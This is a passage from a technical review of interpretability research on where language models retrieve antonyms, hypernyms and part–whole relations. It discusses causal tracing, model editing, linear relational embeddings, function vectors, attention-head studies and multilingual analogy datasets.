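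These results support the order in Geva and colleagues' three-stage account of recall and extend it to tasks about words rather than facts. If antonyms follow the pattern, the final vector would control the task (giving an opposite) well before it controls which word the task applies to (*hot*). But Agarwal pools the eight kinds of prompt, so the results don't show whether *cold* takes effect at the same layer as *Paris*. With only 12 antonym prompts, a separate estimate would also be very uncertain.

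The layers identified also depend on the threshold. In Llama-3-8B, raising it from 20% to 50% moves the layer for the relation from 4 to 14, but the layer for the country only from 18 to 20. Because the relation's influence grows more gradually across layers than the country's, a narrow zone describes the country better than the relation.

### How patching can create a band

The window size is the number of neighbouring layers that researchers restore at once. A wide window can make a retrieval zone look larger than it is or appear to be in the wrong layers.

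Suppose that only layers 12 and 20 matter, that each contributes 0.15 and that their effects add up. A ten-layer window centred on layer *c* covers layers *c* − 5 to *c* + 4. It includes layer 12 when *c* is between 8 and 17, and layer 20 when *c* is between 16 and 25. The resulting curve is above zero at every layer from 8 to 25 and peaks at 0.30 at layers 16 and 17, even though those two layers contribute nothing.

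A window could also explain why layer 5 is so often the strongest layer in the results of Burger and colleagues. They followed the procedure of Meng and colleagues, who usually use a window of ten layers for MLPs. Centred on layer 5, this window covers layers 0 to 9. Windows centred lower contain fewer than ten layers because there are no layers below 0. If the first few MLPs matter most, the peak will tend to fall at layer 5 regardless of which of them is responsible. Seventeen concepts with the same strongest layer would then have, at most, the same ten-layer range in common.

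Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, found a peak that disappeared when they used a narrower window. They traced facts in the diffusion model LLaDA-8B, corrupting the subject by replacing it with blanks. Ten-layer windows gave two peaks at the subject, at layers 0 to 8 and layers 18 to 25. When they tested one layer at a time, only attention in layer 0 had a sizeable effect, about 0.23 on the normalised scale. No single MLP in either peak had an effect above about 0.03. They concluded that the later peak was an artefact of adding up many small, redundant effects.

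To find out what the later layers do, they restored one group of layers while keeping the other corrupted:

| Restored layers | Other group left free | Other group kept corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 8 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| 18 to 25 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

Restoring the later layers works regardless of what happens in the early layers, because the restored vectors already contain the fact. Restoring the early layers, however, works only if the later ones can pass the result on. Guo and colleagues infer that the early layers retrieve the fact and the later ones carry it towards the answer.

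Testing layers one at a time would have missed the early zone, though. Restoring any one of MLPs 1 to 8 had almost no effect, but restoring them all together recovered 0.78, and adding attention in layer 0 raised this to 0.94. Because wide windows can show zones that don't exist, a careful study needs to test both windows and single layers. It should also restore groups of non-adjacent layers to test whether the layers between them are needed.

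How researchers corrupt the prompt can also change how deep retrieval appears to be. Hochman and colleagues repeated their search for alternative chains without the conflicting information about Bill Gates, instead keeping Merkel's latest vector in place through the skipped layers. The chains stayed about the same length but ended later on average, at layer 17.7 rather than 13.9 in Llama and 20.9 rather than 18.1 in Qwen. The researchers suspect that conflicting information forces the model to compute the answer earlier.

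For lexical relations, the total effect can depend on how similar the replacement word is to the original. Replacing *hot* with *big* should make *cold* much less likely, but replacing it with *warm* may barely affect the answer, since *cold* is also a reasonable opposite of *warm*. When the total effect is small, dividing by it magnifies the noise in every layer's score. An experimenter who used distant replacements for antonyms and close ones for hypernyms could therefore find different layer profiles for the two relations just because of the choice of replacements.

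Token position has the largest effect on which layers matter. Hochman and colleagues find that Llama 3.1 8B can usually stop processing the subject by about layer 5, while Agarwal finds that the subject begins to determine the answer in Llama-3-8B at about layer 20. Both models have 32 layers. The results are compatible because the first applies to the subject's position and the second to the end of the prompt.

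Agarwal tested both the subject and final positions in the same models. Replacing the vector at the subject changed the answer in 90–100% of cases in early layers but only 2–4% in late layers. Replacing the final vector had the opposite pattern, with success rising from about 2% to 88–97%. The early success at the subject doesn't show that the model has already retrieved anything, because replacing a word's vector in an early layer is almost the same as typing a different word. The layer at which this replacement stops working is more informative, because by then the final position has received the information needed for the answer.

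Patching the subject does not fix some failures of recall. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, trained small models on invented facts of the form "The capital of X is Y". One model could complete that sentence but never the prompt "- Capital of X:". When the researchers replaced the vector just before the answer with the one from the sentence that worked, accuracy rose from 0% to 96%. Replacing the vector at the country's name had no effect. The models had learned these facts in only one form, so recall of ordinary antonyms may depend less on wording. Still, researchers who test only "The opposite of hot is" could mistake a feature of that wording for a feature of antonymy.

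### Tracing and editing

If causal tracing shows where a model stores a fact, changing the weights there should be the best way to change the fact. Meng and colleagues relied on this idea for ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which alters one MLP so that the model gives a new answer, such as *Paris* for the location of the Space Needle. They used their averaged traces to choose which layer to edit.

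In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this idea on individual facts. They traced 652 facts in the 28-layer GPT-J and tried to edit each one at several layers. At layer 6, the standard choice for ROME, edits worked slightly worse on facts with a stronger tracing effect there (correlation −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to only 94.8%. Many facts had their strongest tracing effects in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet edits in layers 4 to 9 changed them successfully.

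One weakness of this test is that ROME hardly ever failed. Its average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods, measures of success, models and datasets, which makes it less likely that the small variation explains their findings.

The better reply is that an edit can override a fact stored in other layers. An edit at layer 6 can add a signal for *Paris* strong enough to outweigh *Seattle*, even if the model retrieves *Seattle* from layers 16 to 20. Hase and colleagues tested a version of editing closer to tracing, in which the edit must restore the correct answer despite noise in the subject. Tracing results then predicted editing success to some extent, but the choice of layer remained a much better predictor. They still consider causal tracing a reasonable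 way to locate information, but not a guide to which layer to edit.

A related explanation from Hochman and colleagues is that if retrieving a fact requires several steps, an edit can succeed by changing any necessary step, whether or not that step holds most of the information. A successful edit in one band of layers is therefore weak evidence that the model stores the fact there.

In other work the two methods give matching results. Guo and colleagues describe research by Park and Jo on diffusion models in which tracing pointed to early and middle MLPs and edits also worked best there. However, the average tracing effect and the average editing success can peak in the same layer even if tracing results don't help predict which layer is best to edit for a particular fact. Hase and colleagues designed their test to detect this.

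## Linear maps from one word to the other

Researchers can also build a simple substitute for the model from the way its answer depends on an internal vector. If a single matrix turns the vector at *hammer* into the vector from which the model predicts *tool*, then the layers in between compute something fairly simple, at least for this relation. Hernandez and colleagues introduced the method for transformers in 2023 and called the substitute a linear relational embedding (LRE).

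### Approximating many layers with one matrix

For the prompt "A hammer is a kind of", let *s* be the vector at *hammer* after some layer ℓ, and let *o* be the vector at the end of the prompt after the last layer, which the model converts into its prediction. With the rest of the prompt fixed, *o* is a complicated function of *s*, *o* = *F*(*s*).

Hernandez and colleagues approximate *F* near a known subject *s*₀ in the way that a tangent approximates a curve:

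*F*(*s*) ≈ *F*(*s*₀) + *W*(*s* − *s*₀) = *Ws* + *b*, where *b* = *F*(*s*₀) − *Ws*₀

*W* is the Jacobian, a table of derivatives. Each entry gives the rate at which one number in *o* changes when one number in *s* changes slightly. In GPT-J, the table has nearly 17 million entries. They require no training because they follow from the model's weights.

A tangent at *dog* might be a poor guide to *hammer*, so the researchers compute *W* and *b* for eight word pairs and average them. The prompt for each pair starts with the other seven as worked examples, which makes the model more likely to give the intended kind of answer. They then multiply *W* by a constant β:

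LRE(*s*) = β*Ws* + *b*

The constant β is needed because *W* underestimates how much the output changes from one subject to another. For hypernyms in GPT-J, the actual change was about three times what *W* predicted. The researchers chose β = 2.25 for every relation in that model.

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, include β in the constant term as well, which lets them rewrite the approximation as

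LRE(*s*) = average of [*F*(*sᵢ*) + β*Jᵢ*(*s* − *sᵢ*)]

where the *sᵢ* are the example subjects and the *Jᵢ* their Jacobians. The first part is an average answer that is the same for every subject. The second part moves it according to how the new subject differs from the examples.

### From *hammer* to *tool*

Suppose the eight examples include *dog–animal*, *apple–fruit* and *shirt–clothing*, but not *hammer*. With invented numbers, the average answer might give *animal* a score of 5.0 and *tool* a score of 4.0. Before scaling, the second part lowers *animal* by 0.3 and raises *tool* by 0.3, which leaves *animal* ahead by 4.7 to 4.3. With β = 2.25, the shifts are about 0.7, which puts *tool* ahead by 4.7 to 4.3.

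Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the LRE's top token matches the model's. For example, *hammer* counts as a success if *tool* is the top token for both the LRE and GPT-J.

The second measure, causality, runs the map backwards. To make the model call a hammer a fruit, the researchers take the output vector *o*′ for *apple* and calculate the change in the *hammer* vector that should produce it:

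Δ*s* = *W*⁻¹(*o*′ − *o*)

The researchers add Δ*s* to the vector at *hammer* and run the rest of the real model. The edit succeeds if the model's top prediction is now *fruit*. An exact inverse of *W* would magnify the directions in which *W* has almost no effect, so they keep only the directions in which its effect is strongest, 91 of them for hypernyms.

### The 2023 results

Hernandez and colleagues tested their 47 relations mainly in the 28-layer GPT-J. Faithfulness was above 0.6 for almost half of them. The table gives the scores for the six linguistic relations and for hypernymy ("object superclass").

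| Relation | Faithfulness | Causality | Layer used | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative (*big*, *bigger*) | 0.98 | 0.94 | 10 | 57 |
| Past tense | 0.95 | 0.97 | 11 | 76 |
| Superlative | 0.93 | 0.99 | 10 | 79 |
| Object superclass | 0.85 | 0.93 | 7 | 10 |
| Adjective antonym | 0.69 | 0.86 | 8 | 95 |
| First letter | 0.58 | 0.91 | 7 | 25 |
| Last letter | 0.57 | 0.83 | 6 | 18 |

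Hypernyms did better than antonyms here, although antonyms are usually easier for models. One likely reason is that the hypernym set has only ten different answers, so even a rough approximation will often be correct. That can't be the whole explanation, since comparatives have 57 answers and scored almost perfectly. Faithfulness was lowest for the names of people, at 0.06 for companies' chief executives and 0.07 for people's fathers, even though GPT-J had given the right name in every case tested.

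Simpler maps did worse, including one that added the same vector to every subject. Proietti and Lenci used this approach to look for a general part–whole direction and didn't find one. Their result doesn't rule out a linear map from wholes to parts, because a matrix can move *car* towards *wheel* and *tree* towards *leaf* along different directions. However, the 47 relations include no part–whole relation on which to test this.

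### Which layer the subject comes from

The best layers for hypernyms and antonyms were 7 and 8. For all relations with reported scores, the best layer was between the input embedding and layer 11, in the lowest 40% of the model. This pattern is consistent with retrieval-zone dominance, but the way the researchers chose the layers could also have produced it.

They picked the layer with the highest causality score. Edits become less effective at higher layers because attention has already passed information about the original word to the rest of the prompt. Hernandez and colleagues call this leakage. It is unrelated to retrieval and favours low layers for every relation. Rohweder and colleagues tested six layers between 5 and 23 in OLMo 3 7B and chose by faithfulness instead. Layer 17, about halfway up, was best for 15 of their 28 relations, and the best layers for the other 13 were spread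 over the remaining five. The models differ too, so the choice of measure may not account for the whole shift.

A faithful map from layer 7 shows that the vector there contains enough information to determine the answer and that the remaining computation is roughly linear. But the vector may not yet contain *tool*, because *W* summarises everything that happens above layer 7, and a matrix with millions of entries can itself turn information about hammers into that word. The map therefore doesn't show whether retrieval happened before layer 7 or is part of the computation *W* summarises.

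Faithfulness was much lower when the researchers applied the method to the input embeddings, before the first layer. The method therefore depends on some processing of the subject in the lower layers, which is consistent with subject enrichment.

### The late drop

For the relation between athletes and their sports, faithfulness was high when the subject vector came from layers 7 to 17 and fell steeply for later layers. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that a "mode switch" may explain the drop. In the lower layers, the vector at *Messi* holds information about Messi. Higher up, the model may replace it with whatever helps to predict the next word, such as *plays*. This suggests that the model has retrieved the sport by layer 17, since it would otherwise discard information that was still needed.

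As a check, they removed the relation words so that the sport came directly after the name, as in "Roger Federer tennis". Faithfulness then kept improving in the later layers.

However, both curves have to end this way, whatever the model does with *Messi*. After the last layer, the vector at *Messi* can't affect any other position, so in the ordinary prompt the Jacobian is zero and the LRE gives every athlete the same sport. Without the relation words, *Messi* is the final position, so its vector after the last layer is the output vector and the approximation is perfect by construction.

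As with patching at the subject, the layer where the drop begins still suggests when the final position has received the information needed for the answer. That information might be the sport itself or something about Messi from which higher layers still have to compute the sport. The drop is therefore better evidence that the transfer has ended than that the retrieval has ended.

It is also weak evidence that the model erases anything, because the derivative can be near zero even if the vector still contains the sport. A probe trained to read the sport from layer 20 could test whether it is still there.

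### Linearity without the Jacobian

Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, use a probe of roughly this kind. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and the smaller Gemma 2 2B on four properties of sentences: language, tense, subjectivity and truth. For tense, the model first reads a sentence such as "I will be going to the concert" together with a question about its tense, and the researchers record the probabilities it gives to *past*, *present* and *future*. They then train a probe to reproduce those probabilities from the vector of the sentence alone:

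*p*(*y*) ∝ exp(*w*(*y*) · *s* + *b*(*y*))

Here *s* is the sentence's vector at a given layer, and each possible answer *y* has its own weights *w*(*y*) and constant *b*(*y*). Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between two sets of probabilities. The target is the model's answer, right or wrong, so the method needs no list of correct answers.

At Llama's middle layer, the probe matched the model's preferred answers with F1 scores of 0.98 for language, 0.95 for tense, 0.94 for truth and 0.88 for subjectivity. Probes trained on shuffled vectors scored between 0.05 and 0.49. The LRE came close to the probe only for truth. Valer and colleagues conclude that the LRE's Jacobian method misses some linear structure. The comparison was uneven, since the LRE used five examples and a different prompt while the probe learned from thousands of sentences. Still,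 the results mean that a low LRE score is poor evidence that a relation is encoded nonlinearly.

In Llama, language and tense were already easy to read from the early layers, while truth and subjectivity were easiest to read from the middle layers. Towards the top, the predicted probabilities often became less accurate, but the F1 scores hardly fell, and there was no steep drop like the one for athletes. This fits the suspicion that the drop for athletes reflects a lost connection to the answer more than lost information. However, sentence properties with 2 to 20 possible answers are very different from word pairs, so an antonym probe could behave differently.

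The researchers also warn that if a model gives nearly the same answer to everything, a probe can match it trivially by ignoring the input. Gemma came close to this on subjectivity. The same problem could arise with hypernyms if a model answers *animal* for most nouns.

### Inflections, opposites and parts

Two later projects applied linear methods to BATS. Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, built LREs for most of its 40 relations in GPT-J. Faithfulness averaged 95% for 14 morphological relations (those between word forms, such as plurals) and 61% for the others, which cover word meanings and facts about the world.

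Without the constant *b*, the matrix's score fell only to 90% for morphology, but to 40% for the other relations. A plausible explanation is that the constant supplies the general type of answer, such as a colour or an animal, which helps when many subjects have similar answers. Plurals have little in common beyond being plural, so an average plural helps less.

Xia and Kalita left out BATS's gradable antonyms, such as *hot* and *cold*, because of a preprocessing problem. They also took the best result from layers 3 to 9 for each relation, so their averages don't show whether the best layer varies by relation.

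Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara (2026), in *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces*, use a different definition of linearity. They join the vectors of two words into one long vector *e* and look for a matrix *M* such that

‖*Me*‖² = 0 for related pairs, and ‖*Me*‖² ≥ 1 for unrelated pairs

When no matrix does this exactly, they keep the second condition and minimize the error, which is the average for related pairs. They doubled BATS to 100 basic pairs per relation and tested fixed GloVe word vectors and two masked models, RoBERTa and ModernBERT.

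| Relations | GloVe | RoBERTa | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection and derivation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Encyclopaedic facts | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Word meanings, average | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Binary antonyms | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Part–whole | 1.30 | 1.11 | 1.17 |

Relations with many valid answers did worst, and Nedumpozhimana and colleagues infer that models encode them less linearly. But their definition makes a perfect score impossible for many such relations, whatever the model. Suppose that *wheel–car*, *wheel–bicycle* and *door–car* are related pairs, and *door–bicycle* is not. Writing each joined vector in brackets,

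(*door*, *bicycle*) = (*door*, *car*) + (*wheel*, *bicycle*) − (*wheel*, *car*)

If *M* maps all three vectors on the right to zero, it must also map *door–bicycle* to zero. The error therefore partly measures how the correct answers overlap.

The perfect scores are doubtful for a similar reason. The derivational relations have about 125 pairs on average, while even the shortest joined vectors contain 600 numbers. With so few pairs, some matrix will always send all of them to zero, and if the pairs are one-to-one, it normally won't send the unrelated pairs to zero as well. A hundred words matched at random with a hundred others should also get an error of zero. The researchers calculate the error on the same pairs they used to find *M*, and they could fix this simply by testing new pairs. Xia and Kalita did test new pairs, so their results are much better evidence that inflection is more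 linear than meaning.

The 2026 results also provide no evidence about depth, because the vectors from the two language models come only from the final layer. Both words are given, so this is a recognition test.

### Predicting linearity without the relation

LREs work for some relations and fail for others, which Rohweder and colleagues attribute mostly to the subject. If *Paris* is already prominent in the vector at *France*, a linear map can extract it easily, and the relation itself matters less.

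To test this, they built an "entity lens", which uses Jacobians from the neutral prompt "X is known for" instead of a prompt about capitals or languages. They applied it to each subject and recorded how highly the lens ranked the answer the model gives when asked about the relation. Across 28 relations in OLMo 3 7B, the typical rank predicted LRE faithfulness with a correlation of 0.74.

The correlation was weaker in six other models, from 0.43 in GPT-J to 0.69 in Gemma 2 9B. In GPT-J and two of the others, converting the subject's vector directly into a ranking of tokens predicted faithfulness at least as well as the entity lens did. This simpler method also ignores the relation, so its success supports the general idea even where the entity lens did worse. Relations with few distinct answers tended to be more faithful than the lens predicted, which is another reason to be cautious about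 the score of 0.85 for the hypernym relation, which has ten answers.

Another experiment separated the two parts of an LRE. The researchers chose 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. The normal LRE for capitals named 12 of the capitals correctly. When they kept its constant *b* but replaced β*Ws* with the same term from the LRE for largest cities, the combination still named 12. The constant alone named none. In this case, the constant apparently determines the relation, while β*Ws*, which varies with the subject, supplies fairly general information about the country.

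Rohweder and colleagues left out relations between words, since "hot is known for" makes little sense. But one could easily adapt the exchange of terms by combining the constant from "The opposite of hot is" with the subject term from "Another word for hot is". If the result were still *cold*, the subject term would contain general associations of *hot*, and the layer at which the LRE starts to work would be a poor guide to where the model retrieves opposites.

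## Attention heads that carry a relation

To complete "The opposite of hot is", a model needs at least the instruction to give an opposite and the word *cold*. Researchers can look for each in individual attention heads. The best-known method finds heads that carry the instruction, but it doesn't show where the model retrieves *cold*.

### Function vectors

Todd and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. Each of their prompts lists ten example pairs, such as *hot* with *cold* and *big* with *small*, and then a new word, such as *fast*. The prompts never mention opposites, so the model has to work out the task from the examples. In a first test on GPT-J, the researchers averaged the last-token vectors after layer 12 over many antonym prompts and added the average to prompts that contained a word but no examples. GPT-J then produced the word's opposite 24.3% of the time.

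To find which of GPT-J's 448 attention heads supply this instruction, they did the following for each head:

1. They ran the model on 100 normal prompts for a task and averaged the head's output at the last token.
2. They shuffled the answers in other prompts, so that *hot* might appear with *small* and the examples no longer revealed the task.
3. They ran the model on a shuffled prompt, replaced the head's output with its average from step 1, and measured how much more probable the correct answer became.

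This increase is the indirect effect from causal tracing, with shuffled answers in place of noise. The researchers averaged it over 18 tasks, using 25 shuffled prompts per task, and kept the ten heads with the highest averages. The *function vector* for antonyms is the sum of these ten heads' average outputs on antonym prompts. Most of the ten are in early-middle layers, and at the last token they attend mainly to the answers in the examples.

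Adding the function vector at the last token works best in early and middle layers. For most experiments, Todd and colleagues added it about a third of the way through the model, at layer 9 of 28 in GPT-J and layer 26 of 80 in the largest Llama 2 model. With single-word prompts such as "fast:", GPT-J then gave the right antonym (here, *slow*) 48.2% of the time. Even when the word was followed by "can be understood as a synonym for", the antonym appeared within the next five tokens 52.7% of the time, compared with 2.4% without the function vector. These percentages cover only words whose antonym GPT-J could give after seeing ten examples.

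Hendel and colleagues found a similar effect in the same year, using a layer's whole vector instead of selected heads. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), Yin and Steinhardt applied the head-selection measure to 37 of the tasks that Todd and colleagues assembled.

Both teams averaged over tasks before choosing heads, so each model has the same set of heads for all tasks. The position of these heads is therefore poor evidence that antonymy uses the same layers as, say, translation. Todd and colleagues report that the heads have strong effects on many tasks, which suggests that tasks do share heads. But a head that mattered only for antonyms could have a low average effect and not be chosen.

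### The instruction and the opposite word

The function vector for antonyms cannot itself supply the right opposite, because it is the same vector whether the prompt contains *hot* or *fast*. Todd and colleagues also show that it can't work by simply moving one word's vector to its opposite. If adding *v* turned *big* into *small*, it would also have to turn *small* into *big*:

*big* + *v* = *small* and *small* + *v* = *big*

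These equations hold only if *v* is zero. The model must therefore combine the instruction with the word in some more complicated way.

The model could do this in at least two ways. Early layers might already have added *cold* to the vector at *hot*, as in the three-stage account of factual recall, so that the model only has to select it when the instruction arrives. Or the model might look up *cold* only after the instruction arrives. In both cases, the heads that carry the instruction could be in the same place, and adding the function vector could work at the same layers. Evidence about the instruction therefore can't show whether the model retrieves the opposite early or late.

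The layers where insertion fails are slightly more informative. Adding the function vector in late layers has almost no effect, so Todd and colleagues infer that it triggers computation in the middle layers. If insertion after layer 20 fails, some step that depends on the instruction probably happens at or before layer 20. That step could be the lookup of *cold*, but it could also be an attention head fetching information from *hot*. This fits Agarwal's finding that, at the end of the prompt, the relation takes effect before the word does. Late insertion may also fail simply because the residual stream has grown by then, so a vector of fixed size has less influence.

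When Todd and colleagues converted the antonym function vector into a ranking of tokens, the top five were *lesser*, *counterpart*, *wrong*, *negate* and *destroy*. These words suggest reversal in general rather than the answer to a particular prompt. A new vector that gave the same probabilities to the top 100 tokens produced the correct antonym only 4.8% of the time. Matching the probabilities for the whole vocabulary raised this to 39.6%. The increase is less surprising given that some 50,000 probabilities nearly determine a vector of 4,096 numbers.

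Even the instruction is hard to locate in one place. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025), Li, Campbell and colleagues studied 14 simple tasks, including antonyms, in three sizes of Google's Gemma 3. A linear probe could identify the task from tokens throughout the prompt. But when they copied a token's vector into a prompt without examples, the model reliably performed the task only if the vector came from certain tokens, especially the colon just before an answer.

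The middle layers were generally the most effective, though the best layer sometimes varied by task. Li and colleagues tested only every third layer, or every sixth in the largest model, so they could have missed small differences between tasks. Their results also show that information can be readable in many places in a model even when it is usable in only a few of them.

### Heads that turn a word into its opposite

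The most direct search for heads that supply the opposite itself is in an unreviewed forum post. A head's OV (output and value) matrix determines what the head writes when it attends to a token. The author took word vectors after the first layer's processing, multiplied them by each head's OV matrix, and converted the results into scores for output words. If the vector for *hot* gives *cold* the highest score, the head should promote *cold* whenever it attends to *hot*.

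The test used 54 pairs of opposites, with each word a single token. A head's accuracy was the share of the 108 words for which it ranked the opposite highest among those same 108 words. In Pythia-1B, which has 16 layers, the best head was in layer 9 and got just over 60% right, compared with less than 1% for guessing. Some of its errors were reasonable, such as pairing *loud* with *soft* instead of *quiet*.

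The author examined 13 models with 70 million to 3 billion parameters and judged from plots that 11 had such antonym heads. In the other two, Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, the best heads promoted related words of any kind. A head of this type in Pythia-1B linked *north* with *south*, *east*, *west* and *north* itself.

In most of the antonym heads, the OV matrix also approximately reversed some directions in the vector space (its largest eigenvalues were close to −1). One would expect this if opposites differ along a few directions and agree along the rest. However, the author's attempts to change words' meanings by manipulating these directions were inconclusive.

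The author also ran four of the models on a list of opposites and replaced one head's output at a time with its average. In two models, the head with the best antonym score had the largest effect on predictions. In the other two, a different head had the largest effect, perhaps because it helped the model recognise the pattern of the list.

This suggests that the opposite word sometimes comes from a head in the middle layers. But the pairs are mostly textbook opposites, so the heads may only be supplying a word association. The control prompt "Another word for hot is" could again test this. There are also only 108 candidate words, so few are close alternatives to *cold*, such as *warm*, which makes *cold* easier to pick out.

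*Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) describes a more general version of this test. A head's score for a relation is the share of word pairs (*s*, *t*) for which *t* is among the top-scoring tokens when the head receives *s*. Reversing the signs of the token scores identifies heads that suppress *t*. The method works with any list of pairs, so researchers could use it to compare which layers contain antonym, hypernym and part–whole heads.

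### One relation in several formats

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, tested whether function vectors represent antonymy itself or just a particular kind of prompt. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and 70B antonym tasks in English, French and as multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a letter. They also gave the models hypernym tasks (*table*, *furniture*) in the same formats, with Spanish instead of French.

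The function vectors for antonyms were similar in English and French. But the antonym vectors from multiple-choice prompts were closer to the multiple-choice vectors for hypernyms than to the other antonym vectors. These heads therefore carry information about the answer format as well as the relation.

One possible reason was that the heads had been chosen using too narrow a set of prompts. Opiełka and colleagues therefore ranked the heads again by their causal effect on antonyms, using all three formats together. The new top 100 shared 89% of its heads with the top 100 for English alone. Some overlap is expected because the combined set includes the English prompts, so this result does not establish that French or multiple-choice prompts alone would give the same heads.

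They then looked for heads that represent the relation in the same way across formats. For each head, they measured how similar its outputs were for every pair of prompts, then correlated this similarity with whether the two prompts shared a relation. The highest correlation was 0.75. They added up the average outputs of the top three heads to make a *concept vector*, which was much more stable across formats than a function vector. These heads are in early-to-middle layers.

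Many heads that represented the relation well had little causal effect on the answer. The concept vector could also indicate the correct relation when the model answered incorrectly. The researchers then added the vectors to prompts without examples. Function vectors produced the right answer about 50% of the time in the 8B model and 58% in the 70B model, compared with 14% and 2% for concept vectors.

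In prompts that mixed antonym examples with translations into French, a concept vector from French antonym prompts steered the model towards antonyms more effectively than the corresponding function vector. But the researchers had to multiply concept vectors by ten for the best results, and vectors of either kind hardly worked when they came from multiple-choice prompts.

It is also uncertain how abstract the three heads are. The hypernym task uses nouns, while many antonym pairs are adjectives, so a head could separate the tasks partly by part of speech.

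The follow-up paper *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) reports that the heads behind function vectors and those behind concept vectors barely overlap but are in similar layers. It would therefore be hard to tell them apart by patching whole layers. Similarly, finding several relations in the same band of layers would not imply that they share a mechanism, because they could use different heads within it.

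### Writers and cancellers

Heads that respond to a task don't always help with it. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, studied prompts with four labelled pairs of numbers, such as "3,5,A" and "1,2,B". The model had to infer a rule, such as "the label is A if the numbers add up to more than seven", and apply it to a new pair.

Wang calls heads that support the correct label *writers* and heads that suppress it *cancellers*. Both kinds appeared in all six combinations of three Pythia models and two families of rules. Removing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points, from a baseline of only 55–61%.

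A head's role can change with the task. In Pythia-410M, Wang removed groups of cancellers, heads that opposed the right answer on number tasks, and tested the model on antonyms with four examples per prompt. The six cancellers from one family of rules were, as a group, important for getting antonyms right. Removing them lowered the correct antonym's score by 1.56, which would reduce the odds of the correct answer by almost 80% if the scores of all other words stayed the same.

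Removing the three cancellers from the other family of rules changed the antonym score by +0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. All three are also among the six heads, so the large drop must depend on at least one of the other three, which are in layers 10, 13 and 19 of a 24-layer model. Removing one layer 11 head that belongs to both groups lowered the antonym score by 0.069, so that head had a small supporting role of its own.

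The large drop is probably not just due to damaging the model, because removing either group slightly raised the correct answer's score when the task was to name capital cities. But Wang never used antonym prompts to search for heads, and selected them by a different method from Todd and colleagues, so the results don't show which of the original function-vector heads, if any, suppress antonyms.

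Opposing heads can also mask each other's effects in experiments on whole layers. For one family of rules in Pythia-410M, removing the writers lowered the correct label's advantage over the wrong one by 0.25, removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29, and removing both left it unchanged. Writers and cancellers occupy overlapping layers, so disabling a whole band of layers could have little effect even if many heads in it affect the result individually.

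### Hypernyms and parts

Researchers have studied the attention heads involved in hypernymy less than those involved in antonymy. In *Benchmarking and Understanding Compositional Relational Reasoning of LLMs*, Ni, Xiao and colleagues (2024) come close to locating where a model retrieves the answer word. They tested Vicuna-33B, a 60-layer model, on prompts like "John has an apple. Mary has a dog. So Mary has a kind of", where the answer is *animal*. Working backwards from the output, they estimated how much each component contributed to it. They found "predicting heads" that attend to the relevant noun and retrieve its category, such as *vehicle* for *car*.

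The predicting heads differed when the answer was the noun itself instead of its category. This is evidence that some heads specialise in particular relations, although they could all still be in the same band of layers. Because the predicting heads vary with the relation, Ni and colleagues left them out of their later intervention experiments, so the evidence is indirect.

When they asked yes–no questions instead, they found an important group of heads in layers 14 and 15 that respond to whether a statement is true. These heads also helped complete the sentences, but the model then used other heads to produce the answer word. A recognition experiment could therefore find the layers that evaluate whether a statement is true and miss the ones that retrieve the hypernym.

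The closest work on part–whole relations is *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024). A *semantic induction head* attends to one member of a related pair and raises the score of the other. The researchers analysed InternLM2-1.8B (24 layers, 384 heads) using paragraphs annotated with relations that include "part of" and "hyponym of". They measured what share of a head's total boost to the scores of earlier words in the text went to the related word.

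Each of the seven relations studied involved roughly 5 to 15 heads. The relations tended to share some heads, and some heads worked in both directions, from part to whole and from whole to part. The heads for "hyponym of" were among the more concentrated.

However, Ren and colleagues replaced the names of things with single capital letters, because many names spanned several tokens. A model cannot know from training that B is part of F, so these heads can only reflect a relation that the text expresses. The measure also considers only words that have already appeared. Each of these choices prevents the study from testing whether a head can supply *car* when the prompt contains only *wheel*. Proietti and Lenci did look for stored part–whole knowledge, but in the embedding tables rather than in attention heads. There is therefore very little evidence on heads that retrieve parts or wholes from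 memory.

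## Other languages: does the same band of layers serve them all?

Most of the evidence so far about which layers retrieve knowledge comes from English prompts. If one band of layers retrieves opposites, kinds and parts, it should presumably do so in French and Chinese too. Studies of multilingual models suggest that the middle layers represent many concepts similarly in every language, and that the last layers produce a word in the right language. It is less clear whether the last layers only translate an answer or also help to choose it. Very little of this evidence comes from tests of lexical relations.

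### Translating a relation set

Two teams have translated BATS by hand. *„Mann“ is to “Donna” as「国王」is to « Reine »* (Mickus, Calò and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Multilingual Analogy Test Set (MATS), which adapts all of BATS into Dutch, French, German, Italian, Mandarin and Spanish. As in BATS, only ten of its 40 relations concern word meanings. MultiLexBATS, by Gromann and colleagues, contains just those ten but covers 15 languages, including some with little training text, such as Albanian, Lithuanian and the West African language Bambara.

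Some English words have no equivalent in other languages. MultiLexBATS marks only 10 such gaps in French but 225 in Slovak, and mentions *mourning ring* as a term tied to one culture. Other English words share a translation, such as *horn* and *hooter*, which are both listed as parts of a car and are both *Hupe* in German. An English model therefore has two chances to name that part and a German model has one. The translators marked 550 duplicates in German and 1,325 in Croatian, including those already in the English original, and added other words where they could.

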